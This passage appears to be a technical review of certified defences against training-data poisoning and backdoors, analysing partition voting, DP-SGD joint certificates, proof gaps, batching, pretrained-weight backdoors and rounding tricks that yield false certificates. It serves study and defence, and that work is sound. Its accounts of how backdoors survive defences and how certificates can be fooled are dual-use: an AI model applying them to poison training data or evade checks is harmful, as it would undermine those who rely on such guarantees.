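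Adding or removing a record changes one partition and therefore at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the top class to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If 95 of 100 models vote "ship" and 5 vote "truck", the lead is 90, and 45 changes could produce a tie. DPA gives ties to the class with the smaller index, so the certificate covers 45 changes if that class is "ship" and 44 if it is "truck". Without image noise there is no sampling error, because the defender counts every vote.

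The certificate cannot exceed N/2. More partitions raise this limit but leave less data for each model, as Levine and Feizi's results show. The last column gives the largest attack at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

| Data | Partitions | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
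| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Twenty training images per model are enough for a useful vote on MNIST, but even 200 are too few on CIFAR-10. In an earlier comparison, Liu and colleagues reported a maximum of 125 certified changes for DPA on MNIST. That is the ceiling for 250 partitions, and DPA can certify several times as many changes with more partitions.

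If the attacker can change only labels, each model can safely learn visual features from all the pictures and use labels only from its own partition. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, this version reached 89% accuracy and was certified against a median of 392 label flips.

Some data are too sparse to split into many partitions. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partitioning to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. When an attacker could poison both labels and edges, the data could be split into only about ten partitions, and almost no certified accuracy remained against a single poisoned label or edge.

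### Refinements of the vote

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, use each record to train d of Nd models. Each model still trains on 1/N of the data on average, and each poisoned record still reaches 1/N of the models. The certificate improves because it takes into account how those d models vote. If a poisoned record reaches five models and two of them already vote "truck", it can turn only three more votes to "truck". Certified accuracy rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB (traffic signs), but these gains required 32 times as many models.

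DPA also wastes the votes of models that choose neither of the top two classes. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, hold a second round in which every model chooses between the two leaders using its internal scores. This gained as much as 4.73 points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on GTSRB, with no extra training. They also report a gain of 27.7 points over finite aggregation on CIFAR-10, at 20 changes, for a version that trains 32 models on each partition and averages their scores before the election. The run-off itself added at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10, so most of that gain came from the averaging.

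Both refinements still assume that one poisoned example can give an attacker full control of every model trained on it. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for label flips in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. They compute how many flips each model can withstand, then find the fewest flips that would overturn the ensemble's vote. On CIFAR-10, ten partitions analysed this way withstood up to 26.5% more flips in the median than 1,000 partitions. The exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks, whose training is equivalent to a simpler kernel method.

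Defenses against general poisoning may have limited room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that the number of poisons a dataset can tolerate is proportional to its size divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If this is true, DPA and finite aggregation are within a constant factor of the optimum, provided they use the most data-efficient learner.

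Real attacks may do less damage than the worst case. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tests an attack that poisons 10% of the preference data used to train a language model. For one target, voting among 20 models cut the attack's success rate from 35.7% to 1.5%. DPA could not have guaranteed this result, because with 20 partitions it can certify robustness to at most ten changed records.

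### Adding noise to the test picture

DPA's certificate compares two training sets on the same test image. If that image contains a trigger, the certificate shows that a model trained on clean data would give the triggered image the same label. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore counts backdoors as covered only if the trigger does not work on a model trained on clean data. Adding noise to the test image removes this condition for triggers of norm up to ρ.

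To combine the two defences, Saxena and colleagues treat DPA as a randomised mechanism that picks one of the N partitions with equal probability. The fixed rule φ is to train a model on that partition and classify the picture with it, so the probability of "ship" is the share of models that vote for it.

Suppose an attack changes R partitions. With probability 1 − R/N, the mechanism picks an unchanged partition, which is equally likely under both training sets, so the privacy loss is zero. With probability R/N it picks a changed partition, which could not have come from the other training set, so the loss is infinite. For ε ≥ 0, only the infinite loss contributes to the profile, and δ(ε) = R/N. For negative ε, the profile is 1 − (1 − R/N)e^ε. Converting it gives the trade-off function

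f(α) = max{1 − R/N − α, 0}.

The certificate from the privacy profile then requires p1 − p2 > 2R/N. This is DPA's condition without the tie-break.

Now add any inference mechanism with profile δ_b(ε), such as Gaussian noise on the picture. The choice of partition and the image noise are independent, so their privacy losses add. If the partition has changed, the total loss is infinite whatever the noise does, and this case contributes R/N to the profile. Otherwise the total is the loss of the inference mechanism alone, which contributes its own profile, weighted by 1 − R/N. The composed profile is therefore

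δ_c(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N)·δ_b(ε).

Inserting this into the conversion formula gives

f_c(α) = sup over ε of e^(−ε)·(1 − R/N − (1 − R/N)·δ_b(ε) − α).

The factor 1 − R/N can come out of the whole expression if α is divided by it. What remains is the trade-off function f_b of the inference mechanism:

f_c(α) = (1 − R/N)·f_b(α/(1 − R/N)) for α ≤ 1 − R/N, and 0 above that.

Additions and removals have the same effect on this profile, so the defender needs one check for each R instead of R + 1.

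### The example with 100 partitions

For Gaussian noise, the guaranteed share of the top class after the attack is

(1 − R/N)·Φ(Φ⁻¹((p1 − R/N)/(1 − R/N)) − ρ/σ_test).

Take N = 100, R = 20, p1 = 0.95, p2 = 0.05 and σ_test = 0.25, again as an illustrative calculation. In the worst case, the attacker takes over 20 models that had answered "ship" on every noisy copy. The other 80 models supply the remaining 75 points of the 95%, so they answer "ship" 93.75% of the time. The perturbation can then lower only their share. "Ship" keeps its majority as long as

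0.8 × Φ(1.534 − ρ/0.25) > 0.5,

which holds up to ρ ≈ 0.30. For the same p1 and p2, the DP-SGD example gave 0.33.

The certified ρ falls from 0.41 with no changed records (R = 0) to 0.36 at R = 10, 0.22 at R = 30 and 0.10 at R = 40, and reaches zero at R = 45.

The defender could also chain two separate bounds, in which case the order affects the certified radius. At R = 20, applying the poisoning bound first leaves "ship" with 75% and certifies a radius of only 0.17, while applying the perturbation bound first certifies 0.28. The composed certificate accounts for the fact that the attacker cannot win the same vote twice, so it improves on the better order, but only slightly.

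These figures do not show which training method is better, because the two methods reach different p1 in practice. With 100 partitions of CIFAR-10, each DPA model trains on only 500 images, while each DP-SGD model can use all 50,000 but learns from clipped and noisy gradients. The parameters are also arbitrary. With 200 partitions and the same votes, DPA's limit would be 90 changes instead of 45, but models trained on 250 images each would probably not produce the same votes.

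### Fixed models and fresh draws

DP-SGD needs a new training run for each vote, whereas DPA takes its votes from N fixed models. When noise is added to the image, the defender has to estimate p1 by sampling, but each draw can reuse one of these models on a fresh noisy copy of the image. A hundred trained models can therefore provide 100,000 independent draws, which would take 100,000 training runs with DP-SGD.

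Saxena and colleagues also train the DPA models on noisy pictures, but the procedure stays deterministic, as the method requires.

Under DPA, each changed partition can flip up to 1/N of the votes, and no certificate is possible once the attacker controls half the models, even if all N models agree. Under DP-SGD, each poison slightly shifts the whole distribution of models, so the first few do less damage than under DPA, and R has no fixed ceiling. However, the number of trained models still limits how many changes the defender can certify.

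DPA gives no useful privacy guarantee. Even with one changed record and 100 partitions, δ is 0.01 at every ε ≥ 0, far above the usual 10⁻⁵. The random choice of a partition is also used only in the proof. In practice all the models vote, and anyone who can inspect them may be able to tell which training set produced them.

PATE also trains models on separate parts of the data, but makes training private by adding noise to the models' votes. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) found it effective against backdoors, and attribute this to the way it divides the data among models.

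### What counts as one change

Replacing a record can affect two partitions. For example, stamping a white 3×3 square on the black corner of a greyscale picture raises the sum of its pixel values by 2,295. With 100 partitions, this always moves the picture to a different partition, so one partition loses a record and another gains one. Levine and Feizi therefore count a replacement as two changes, as the DP-SGD certificate does. A label flip is an exception under DPA. The sum of the pixel values doesn't depend on the label, so the record stays in the same partition and the flip affects only one vote. Under DP-SGD, a label flip still counts as two changes.

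In the theorem of Saxena and colleagues, a substitution counts as one change, but the proof relies on R changes affecting at most R partitions. If records are assigned to partitions by Levine and Feizi's pixel sum, an addition, removal or label flip affects only one partition, but altering a picture can move it from one partition to another, which affects both. Twenty stamped pictures can affect 40 partitions, so the certified ρ in the example is 0.10, not 0.30. A defender could count each substitution once by assigning records by an identifier that the attacker cannot change.

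The backdoor that stamps and relabels 5% of the company's pictures is far larger than the certificate covers, whichever way the defender counts. It can change 5,000 votes, so DPA would need more than 10,000 partitions to withstand it, with fewer than five pictures in each.

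## Measured certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The strength of either joint certificate depends on how often the trained models agree, which can only be measured by experiment. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* reports tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, first against poisoning alone and then against two kinds of joint attack. It plots certified accuracy against R but does not state the values in the text.

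### The trained models

Every model is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. MNIST digits have one grey channel, which Saxena and colleagues copy into three so the same network can process them. DP-SGD runs with σ_train = 3, C = 1 and an expected batch size of 128. The main poisoning experiments use 8 epochs (passes through the data), which take 3,125 steps on CIFAR-10 and 3,750 on MNIST. Other runs use 10, 12 and 15 epochs.

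Batch normalisation, a standard part of ResNet-18, normally rescales a layer's activations by the mean and variance of the current batch. This lets one record affect the gradients of all the others, so clipping would not limit its influence. Saxena and colleagues therefore freeze these statistics at their pretraining values. Private training more often uses group normalisation, which treats each picture separately, but freezing gave much higher accuracy in their experiments. They also use 50 randomly augmented copies of each picture, a method from earlier work on private image classification. The algorithm averages the copies' gradients before clipping, so each record still contributes one gradient of length at most C.

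The DPA models start from the same pretrained weights. Each trains on its own partition for up to 400 epochs and stops early if training accuracy has not improved for 100 epochs.

The experimental details omit the number of models trained with DP-SGD and the inference noise in most of the joint experiments, and no later version or released code seems to supply them. The number of models limits how many changes can be certified. When all models agree, the Gaussian approximation with α = 0.001 and 8 epochs on CIFAR-10 gives a limit of about 30 changes for 100 models, 49 for 1,000 and 64 for 10,000.

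### How much the privacy profile gains

Saxena and colleagues correct the Rényi bound of Liu and colleagues, then compare their own certificate, which uses the privacy profile, with both the original and corrected bounds. They conclude that the privacy profile certifies more than the earlier analysis. On the same models, the profile must certify at least as much as the corrected Rényi bound, because both are valid and the profile is tight. The original Rényi bound has no valid proof, so theory doesn't determine how it compares with the other two.

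The table gives illustrative estimates of these gaps for 8 epochs on CIFAR-10, calculated from the training settings rather than read from the plots. The third row is a Rényi bound that uses the actual number of changed records in each batch. Saxena and colleagues do not plot this bound.

| Bound | Certified R, p1 = 0.95 | Certified R, 1,000 models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy profile | 33 | 49 |
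| Rényi, as published | 26 | 42 |
| Rényi, exact batches | 25 | 40 |
| Rényi, corrected | 4 | 4 |

The corrected bound divides the noise multiplier by R, so at five changes the total divergence over 3,125 steps is already too large for any useful order. Most of the gap between the profile and the corrected bound therefore comes from the bound's crude treatment of groups, not from Rényi privacy itself. In the first example, a careful Rényi analysis would certify 25 changes, and the full profile certifies 33.

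Even 33 changes are few. They cover an attacker who stamps and relabels 16 of the 50,000 training pictures, since each replacement counts twice.

Saxena and colleagues report that certification gets worse with more epochs. The effect of each poisoned example grows with the square root of the number of steps, so if the votes stayed at p1 = 0.95, the largest certified R on CIFAR-10 would fall from 33 at 8 epochs to about 29 at 10, 27 at 12 and 24 at 15. Longer training could compensate by making the models agree more often, but certifying 33 changes at 15 epochs would require p1 to rise from 0.95 to nearly 0.99.

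### Against partitioned training

For poisoning alone, the comparison uses DPA with 100 partitions on CIFAR-10 and with 100, 150 and 200 on MNIST. Each DPA curve must reach zero by the radius R equal to half its number of partitions, which is 50, 75 or 100.

The DPA curves in this comparison use at most 200 partitions, which is few for MNIST. Levine and Feizi used 1,200 and reported a median of 448 certified changes, far more than any DPA curve here reaches. With the settings above, DP-SGD would certify about 54 changes on MNIST if 1,000 models all agreed, and about 85 if 100,000 did. More training noise or fewer steps would raise this limit but reduce accuracy somewhat. A DP-SGD curve above the DPA curves on MNIST would therefore show only that DP-SGD beats DPA with at most 200 partitions, not that it is the better defence on that dataset.

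CIFAR-10 is a fairer test, because Levine and Feizi's results there got worse as the number of partitions grew. But they trained their networks from scratch. A pretrained network needs fewer examples, so the best number of partitions may well be higher here, and the experiments tried only one number.

Both datasets have ten classes and small images, and all models share one architecture and one set of starting weights. This lack of variety matters little for comparing DP-SGD bounds, because the order of two valid bounds does not depend on what the images show, given the same votes and training settings. The comparison between DP-SGD and DPA could easily change on other data, because it depends on whether a model loses more accuracy from clipped, noisy gradients or from a small training set. For example, a task with 1,000 classes would be harder for DPA, since a partition of 500 images could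 not contain every class.

### Adding a test perturbation

The first joint experiment lets the attacker add or remove up to R training records and move the test image by a fixed ℓ2 distance. On CIFAR-10, Saxena and colleagues compare DP-SGD trained for 10 epochs against DPA with 100 partitions. On MNIST, they compare DP-SGD trained for 8 epochs against DPA with 100 and 130 partitions. They plot results for a range of test perturbations but do not say which method is better overall.

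Two effects determine where a DP-SGD curve can cross a DPA curve. At small R, poisons do less damage under DP-SGD than under DPA. Near the right-hand end, the number of sampled votes determines which curve extends further. For a CIFAR-10 picture that every vote labels correctly and a perturbation of one standard deviation of the inference noise, DPA can draw 100,000 votes from its 100 models and certifies up to 49 changes. DP-SGD certifies about 40 changes with 1,000 trained models and about 54 with 10,000, so its curve can end before or after DPA's.

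The heights of the curves at R = 0 depend on how accurately each type of model classifies noisy images, and no theorem predicts that accuracy. An experiment that varied the number of partitions, epochs and trained models within a fixed computing budget would better show which method to choose.

### Small changes to training pictures

The second joint experiment covers a weaker attacker than one who adds records and chooses all of their content. This attacker can alter up to R existing training images, each by at most a given ℓ2 distance, and can also perturb the test image. Clean-label poisoning attacks have this form. To certify against this attacker, Saxena and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to the training images. They report results for MNIST, with 8 epochs of DP-SGD, input noise of 0.2 and a test perturbation of 0.2. Each plot fixes the ratio of the training perturbation to the noise.

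The certificate relies on Theorem G.1 in their appendix. Suppose the attacker moves a picture by a distance r and training then adds noise with standard deviation σ_in. The clean and altered pictures now have overlapping distributions, so the same noisy picture could have come from either. It is possible to pair the two random draws so that they are identical with probability 1 − w, where

w = 2Φ(r/(2σ_in)) − 1.

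Here w is the total variation distance between the two noisy distributions, so no pairing of their draws can make them identical with probability above 1 − w. If r = σ_in, then w = 0.383, and under the best pairing the original and altered inputs are identical after noise is added in 62% of draws.

In the remaining draws, the proof assumes the worst and treats the altered pictures as completely different records. If δ_K(ε) is the profile for replacing K pictures in one training step, computed from the dominating pair of Schuchardt and colleagues, the theorem states that

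δ(ε) ≤ w·δ_K(ε).

The benefit nearly disappears when the alteration is much larger than the noise. The poisoning attack by Mehra and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 colour values by up to 0.03, so the norm of the change across all 3,072 values could reach 1.66. At that norm, with σ_in = 0.2, w would be above 0.9999 and the noise would add almost no protection.

Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues (2025) reached an earlier result in a similar way in *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting*. They add noise to the parts of a time series that a model trains on and show that this reduces the probability that a sensitive value affects a training step. Comparing the two results reveals several gaps in Theorem G.1.

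### One picture or all of them

In the theorem, r is the norm of the change to K records, and it is unclear whether r limits each picture or all of them together. The experiment limits each picture separately, but the proof pairs the noisy versions of the whole group, whose total distance is r√K if every picture moves by r. For 20 pictures and r = σ_in, w should then be 0.975 instead of 0.383.

With the smaller w, the theorem is false in general. A counterexample is a step that includes all 20 pictures and adds almost no noise to the gradients. Each gradient points in one of two opposite directions, depending on whether the noisy picture is closer to its clean or altered version. One gradient is only weak evidence of whether the pictures were altered, but the sum of all 20 shows which direction most of them point. The total variation distance between the clean and altered outcomes is then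 0.92, while the theorem would limit it to 0.383.

Pairing each picture separately repairs the proof. Each of the K pictures then differs with probability w, independently of the others, so the number that differ follows a binomial distribution. Since the hockey-stick divergence is jointly convex,

δ(ε) ≤ Σₖ Binom(k; K, w)·δₖ(ε), for k from 0 to K.

Here δₖ is the profile for replacing k pictures, and δ₀(ε) = max{1 − e^ε, 0}. For long training runs with weak individual steps, this valid bound gives a stronger certificate than the theorem's formula. One example is MNIST at 8 epochs with p1 = 0.95, r = σ_in and a test perturbation of one standard deviation of the inference noise. Under the Gaussian approximation, the defender can certify about 15 altered pictures by treating them as replaced outright. The theorem's formula with w = 0.383 gives 24, and the repaired bound gives 38. This particular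 error therefore probably did not inflate the plotted certificates.

### Negative values of ε

The theorem also fails for negative ε. The hockey-stick divergence between two identical distributions is zero when ε ≥ 0 but 1 − e^ε when ε < 0, and the proof sets the contribution of the identical draws to zero in both cases.

The stated bound is at most 0.383 at r = σ_in, but the privacy profile of any mechanism is at least 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632, at ε = −1. Using 0.383 in the certificate with p1 = 0.95 would guarantee the top class a probability of at least e × (0.95 − 0.383), or 1.54, which is impossible. Negative values of ε matter in practice because both terms of the certificate often reach their maximum there.

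The missing term is (1 − w)(1 − e^ε), which the defender has to add to the bound for negative ε. The repaired sum already includes it through δ₀. Saxena and colleagues also prove that the profile at −ε follows from the profile of the reverse attack at ε, which leads to the same correction. If their software used this identity to derive the negative side, the plotted certificates are unaffected, but the theorem as written does not justify them. Schuchardt and colleagues avoid the problem in the forecasting paper by stating separate bounds for positive and negative ε. They also put w inside the distribution of the training step, where it lowers the probability that the sensitive value appears, instead of multiplying the final divergence by w.

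### Fresh noise at every step

Theorem G.1 covers one training step, which adds noise to the pictures, samples a batch and releases a noisy gradient. Adding up T such steps is valid only if training draws new noise for every picture at each step. If training instead adds noise once and stores the result, every step uses the same noisy pictures. If the noisy versions of an altered picture and the clean one differ in the first step, they then differ in every later step too, so the noise no longer has an independent chance of hiding the change at each step. The defender could still apply the argument once to the whole run, with δ_K as the profile of all T steps, but that gives a different certificate.

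The forecasting paper explicitly distinguishes its noise, which is part of every training step, from noise added once before training. Saxena and colleagues write only that they add noise to the training samples.

Training also has to add the noise to a picture before making the 50 augmented copies, so that they all share it. If each copy had its own noise, the averaged gradient would combine 50 independently noised copies of the same altered picture. For r = σ_in, the probability that at least one copy reveals the change could then be as high as 0.9996, and the training noise would again offer almost no protection.

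## What the joint certificate costs and assumes

### One training run per vote

Each vote behind the joint certificate needs its own training run. If a share q of all runs produced models that always answer "truck", the probability that n independent runs include no such model would be (1 − q)^n. The company can rule out a given q at 99.9% confidence only if this probability is below 0.001. If all n models agree, the bound is therefore 0.001^(1/n), and showing each model more noisy copies of the picture cannot raise it.

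*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an extreme example of how dependent votes can produce a false certificate. A classifier that answers 0 on its first million calls and 1 on every call after that would receive a certificate for the label 0 that is false for all the later calls.

The table shows how the number of models limits R under the simple Gaussian approximation, with the CIFAR-10 settings at 8 epochs and no test perturbation. The closer estimate, which allows for several poisons in one batch, gives 49 instead of 51 for 1,000 models.

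| Trained models, all agreeing | Lower bound on p1 | Largest certified R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 67 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 79 |

By the same formula, certifying 100 changes would take more than 7 million models.

Each model also takes a lot of computation to train. Eight passes through 50,000 pictures, with 50 augmented copies of each, require 20 million gradient computations, so 1,000 models require 20 billion. Training 100 DPA models on 500 pictures each for at most 400 epochs requires up to 20 million in total, about as many as a single DP-SGD model.

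Saxena and colleagues acknowledge this overhead, but reply that certification happens offline and can often run in parallel. The training runs are independent, so with enough processors the company could finish 1,000 of them in the time of one, although the total computation would stay the same. It can also reuse the models for every test picture, adding fresh noise to each. But if the company changes its training data, it has to train all the models again. The vote also has to happen online, because the smoothed classifier labels each new picture by running many models, and 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 take up about 45 gigabytes.

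Reusing the models also links the errors of different certificates. Each certificate is wrong with probability at most 0.001, but an unrepresentative set of models could produce many false ones at once. To be 99.9% confident that the certificates for 10,000 test pictures are all correct, the company could set α to 0.0000001 for each. With 1,000 models, this would lower the largest certified R from 51 to about 45.

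### What the noise does to accuracy

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and DP-SGD adds noise to the gradient for each. With σ_train = 3 and C = 1, the noise vector has length about 10,000, while the sum of 128 clipped gradients has length at most 128. A single step is therefore almost entirely noise, and the network learns only because the useful part accumulates over thousands of steps.

The joint certificate also requires these models to classify noisy images correctly. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether privately trained models can. The team fine-tuned a small pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for all private models, and certified the resulting models using the method of Cohen and colleagues. The table gives the results in per cent for σ_test = 0.25.

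| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 9.5 |
| DP-SGD | 89.7 | 3.3 |
| DP-SGD with noisy copies | 87.6 | 41.8 |
| DP-SGD with adversarial copies | 87.9 | 44.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that standard DP-SGD is not enough for strong certificates. But ordinary training also did badly, so most of the failure seems to come from training without noisy images. On MNIST, standard DP-SGD certified more test images than ordinary training did, 88.3% against 83.6%.

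Their remedy, DP-CERT, adds several noisy copies of each picture to training. The algorithm averages the gradients of each picture's copies before clipping, as with the augmented copies described earlier, so the privacy guarantee does not change. The number of copies made little difference to certified accuracy. Adversarial copies, which the algorithm makes hard to classify, gained 2.5 points here but did worse than plain noise on CIFAR-10 at higher noise levels. Wu and colleagues recommend plain noise because it takes much less computation.

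Clipping may help explain why some private models are fragile. It reduces the influence of unusual pictures, which tend to have large gradients, so the network may never learn them properly. Its output then changes steeply around those pictures. Training on noisy copies made the output change more slowly, and pictures around which it changed slowly had larger certified radii.

A low certified accuracy may not show that a classifier has learned anything. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier with a constant output certifies its one label at every radius. On CIFAR-10, such a classifier would have a certified accuracy of 10%, about the same as the 9.8% that Wu and colleagues measured for plain DP-SGD at σ_test = 0.5.

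Their results do not show how accurate models for the joint certificate can be, because that certificate needs much stronger privacy. Under the Gaussian approximation, ε = 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵ lets one record shift the outcome by about 0.72 standard deviations. Even if 1,000 models trained at this privacy level all agreed, the company could certify only three changed records. The CIFAR-10 settings of Saxena and colleagues correspond to ε ≈ 0.15 at the same δ, or a shift of 0.048 standard deviations per record.

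### Private and smoothed, but not certified against poisoning

DP-CERT uses the same two kinds of noise as the joint certificate, but for a different purpose. It adds noise during training to protect the privacy of the training records, and it adds noise to the test image to certify a single trained model against perturbations. It does not measure how often other training runs would give the same label, so it does not certify against poisoning.

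The same is true of the three earlier systems that Wu and colleagues compare with DP-CERT. SecureSGD combines PixelDP with private training that adds different amounts of noise to different parts of the gradient. StoBatch trains a network on images reconstructed by a private autoencoder. TransDenoiser places a denoiser in front of a classifier and perturbs input gradients during training. On CIFAR-10 at the same privacy level, DP-CERT had up to 2.5 times the certified accuracy of TransDenoiser, the best of the three. However, Wu and colleagues took the older systems' results from an earlier publication rather than rerunning them.

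Later work has pursued other goals. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses input noise to protect the privacy of the person who submits the input. The vision-transformer paper returns to PixelDP and improves certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 to 11 percentage points through adversarial training, but its training is not private.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the two goals to conflict. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, prove a bound on the loss under attack for a simple network trained with DP-SGD. The noise causes the network to learn random patterns unrelated to the classes, which an attacker can exploit. The bound therefore includes a term proportional to √T, the noise and the dimension of the data. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and artificial data, so it explains a tendency but does not predict the accuracy of a ResNet-18. *Trustworthy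 AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports the same tendency in larger models.

Saxena and colleagues accept that robustness can reduce accuracy, and they expect better training methods to make the drop smaller. The results with noisy copies support that expectation for test-time certificates at ε = 3, but there is much less evidence for it at the privacy level that a useful poisoning certificate requires.

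### If the training data are already poisoned

A certificate computed from poisoned data still covers the clean version if the two are within distance R of each other. It guarantees less about attacks on the clean version, because it covers only datasets within R of the one the company used.

Suppose the certificate holds for R = 40, and the company's data are at most 15 additions or removals away from the clean data. Then the certificate covers any attack that makes up to 25 such changes to the clean data. An attack that makes 40 changes could produce a dataset 55 changes away from the company's, which the certificate doesn't cover.

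If an attacker makes more than R changes to the training data, the certificate can support the attacker's label. If someone has stamped and relabelled 250 pictures, the clean dataset is 500 changes away. All the models may have learned the backdoor and agree on "truck", and the company would correctly certify "truck" for about 50 changes. The published certified accuracies don't measure this effect, because the models in those experiments trained on clean data.

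The certificate also assumes that the company fixes the training procedure in advance. If the company chooses the number of steps or the learning rate by trying several values on the same data, a poisoner may influence the choice. The proof compares two datasets under one procedure, so it would not cover this influence.

### Pretrained weights

Saxena and colleagues start every model in their experiments from the same ImageNet weights, and R counts only changes to the MNIST or CIFAR-10 data used for fine-tuning. Changing a single image in ImageNet could alter the starting weights, and the certificate does not limit that effect. The frozen batch-normalisation statistics also come from pretraining.

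If the pretrained weights contain a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, all 1,000 models inherit it, and adding more models to the vote does not help. The models would agree on the wrong label for pictures with the trigger, so that label would get a large certified radius. An attacker who publishes pictures on the web may be able to poison both the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets, but the certificate counts only the pictures in the fine-tuning dataset.

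This threat is realistic for large pretraining datasets. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, language models learned backdoors during pretraining, and even the largest models did so despite training on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

Training from scratch would extend the certificate to all the data but lower accuracy. Xu and Chen cite earlier work in which public pretraining improved the accuracy of private models by 30% over training from scratch. They also prove that this benefit shrinks as the features of the public and private datasets diverge. A defender with unusual images, such as medical scans, may therefore have to trust the pretrained weights and gain little from them.

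### How the batches are drawn

The privacy calculation assumes Poisson sampling, but many programs instead shuffle the records at the start of each epoch. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) reports that it has become common to shuffle and still use the Poisson analysis, and finds a substantial gap between the privacy of the two methods.

A poisoned record appears once in every epoch with shuffling, whereas Poisson sampling at an expected batch size of 128 leaves it out of an entire epoch about 37% of the time. Shuffled batches also depend on each other, because a record in one batch cannot appear in another during the same epoch. The joint certificate multiplies the dominating pairs of separate steps, which is not valid for dependent batches.

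Ignoring the protection from random batches and counting only the noise still gives a rough bound for shuffling. Over eight epochs, one record then appears in eight known steps and shifts each by a third of a standard deviation, for a total of √8/3, or 0.94. This is about 20 times the 0.048 from the Poisson calculation. The true value may be much lower, but the company cannot assume it is 0.048.

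The privacy gap between shuffling and Poisson sampling depends on the amount of noise. In an analysis of a single epoch, *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) reports that shuffling can lose much more privacy than Poisson sampling when σ_train is small. With σ_train = 3, the two methods may be close. The ResNet-18 runs of Liu and colleagues used σ_train = 0.2, where the choice could matter a lot. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), which audits the privacy of shuffled training, confirms that state-of-the-art programs often shuffle while reporting the Poisson guarantee.

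Poisson sampling is harder to run on large datasets because the batches vary in size. *Scalable DP-SGD* reports no known earlier use of Poisson sampling to train with DP-SGD on massive datasets. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still describes shuffling as the usual method and analyses it for that reason.

The sampling rate must also be fixed. If the company sets γ to 128 divided by the number of records, an attacker who adds pictures slightly lowers the rate for every other picture. The dominating pair does not include this effect.

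### The models that the company deploys

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, whose probabilities average over every possible training run. The company can only deploy the models it has trained, and their vote may differ from g's prediction.

In the earlier example with R = 20 and ρ = 0.3, an attack within the limits leaves "ship" with at least 54.5% of the probability. If the attacker cannot see the models, the deployed votes behave like random draws from this distribution. In the worst case, 100 models would fail to give "ship" a majority about 20% of the time, and 1,000 models would fail about 0.2% of the time.

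An attacker with copies of the deployed models can search for a perturbation that works on those models in particular. It might change their predictions even if most freshly trained models would keep theirs, and g would therefore keep its label. The binomial calculation does not apply because the attacker chose the perturbation after seeing which models were drawn.

This problem affects the noise on the picture less, because the company can draw new noise for every query. The company can also treat its deployed models as one fixed classifier and certify it with the method of Cohen and colleagues, using as many noisy pictures as it likes. The resulting radius is valid against an attacker who knows the models, but it doesn't cover poisoning. To keep the joint guarantee against such an attacker, the company would have to train new models after receiving the picture.

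DPA does not have this weakness because its proof applies to exactly the N models the company deploys, so only the noise on the picture is sampled.

The training noise must also be unpredictable. If an attacker knows the random seed before choosing the poisons, each training run is a fixed calculation that the attacker can simulate, and the noise no longer limits how much the poisons can change the result.

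### Computers round their numbers

The proofs assume Gaussian noise that can take any real value, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision. Adding noise to a pixel can therefore produce only some of the values the computer can represent, and these depend on the original pixel.

Voráček and Hein used this to build a false certificate. Their classifier looks at one pixel, subtracts 210/255 from its noisy value, adds 210/255 back and checks whether the result equals the noisy value it started with. This nearly always holds if the original pixel was 210/255, but only about 46% of the time if it was 0. With σ_test = 0.5 and 100,000 draws, the standard method certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, even though the pixel value 0 is 0.82 away and receives the other label.

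The trick also works on whole images. Voráček and Hein merged the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although each image had an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass a safety test. For the ordinary image classifiers they tried, a corrected procedure gave nearly the same certificates as the standard one. The corrected procedure takes hardly any extra time on images with the usual 256 brightness levels, so there is little reason not to use it.

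Other kinds of certificates have similar problems. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) searched for harmful rounding errors and found adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear models and of a network checked by a well-known verifier.

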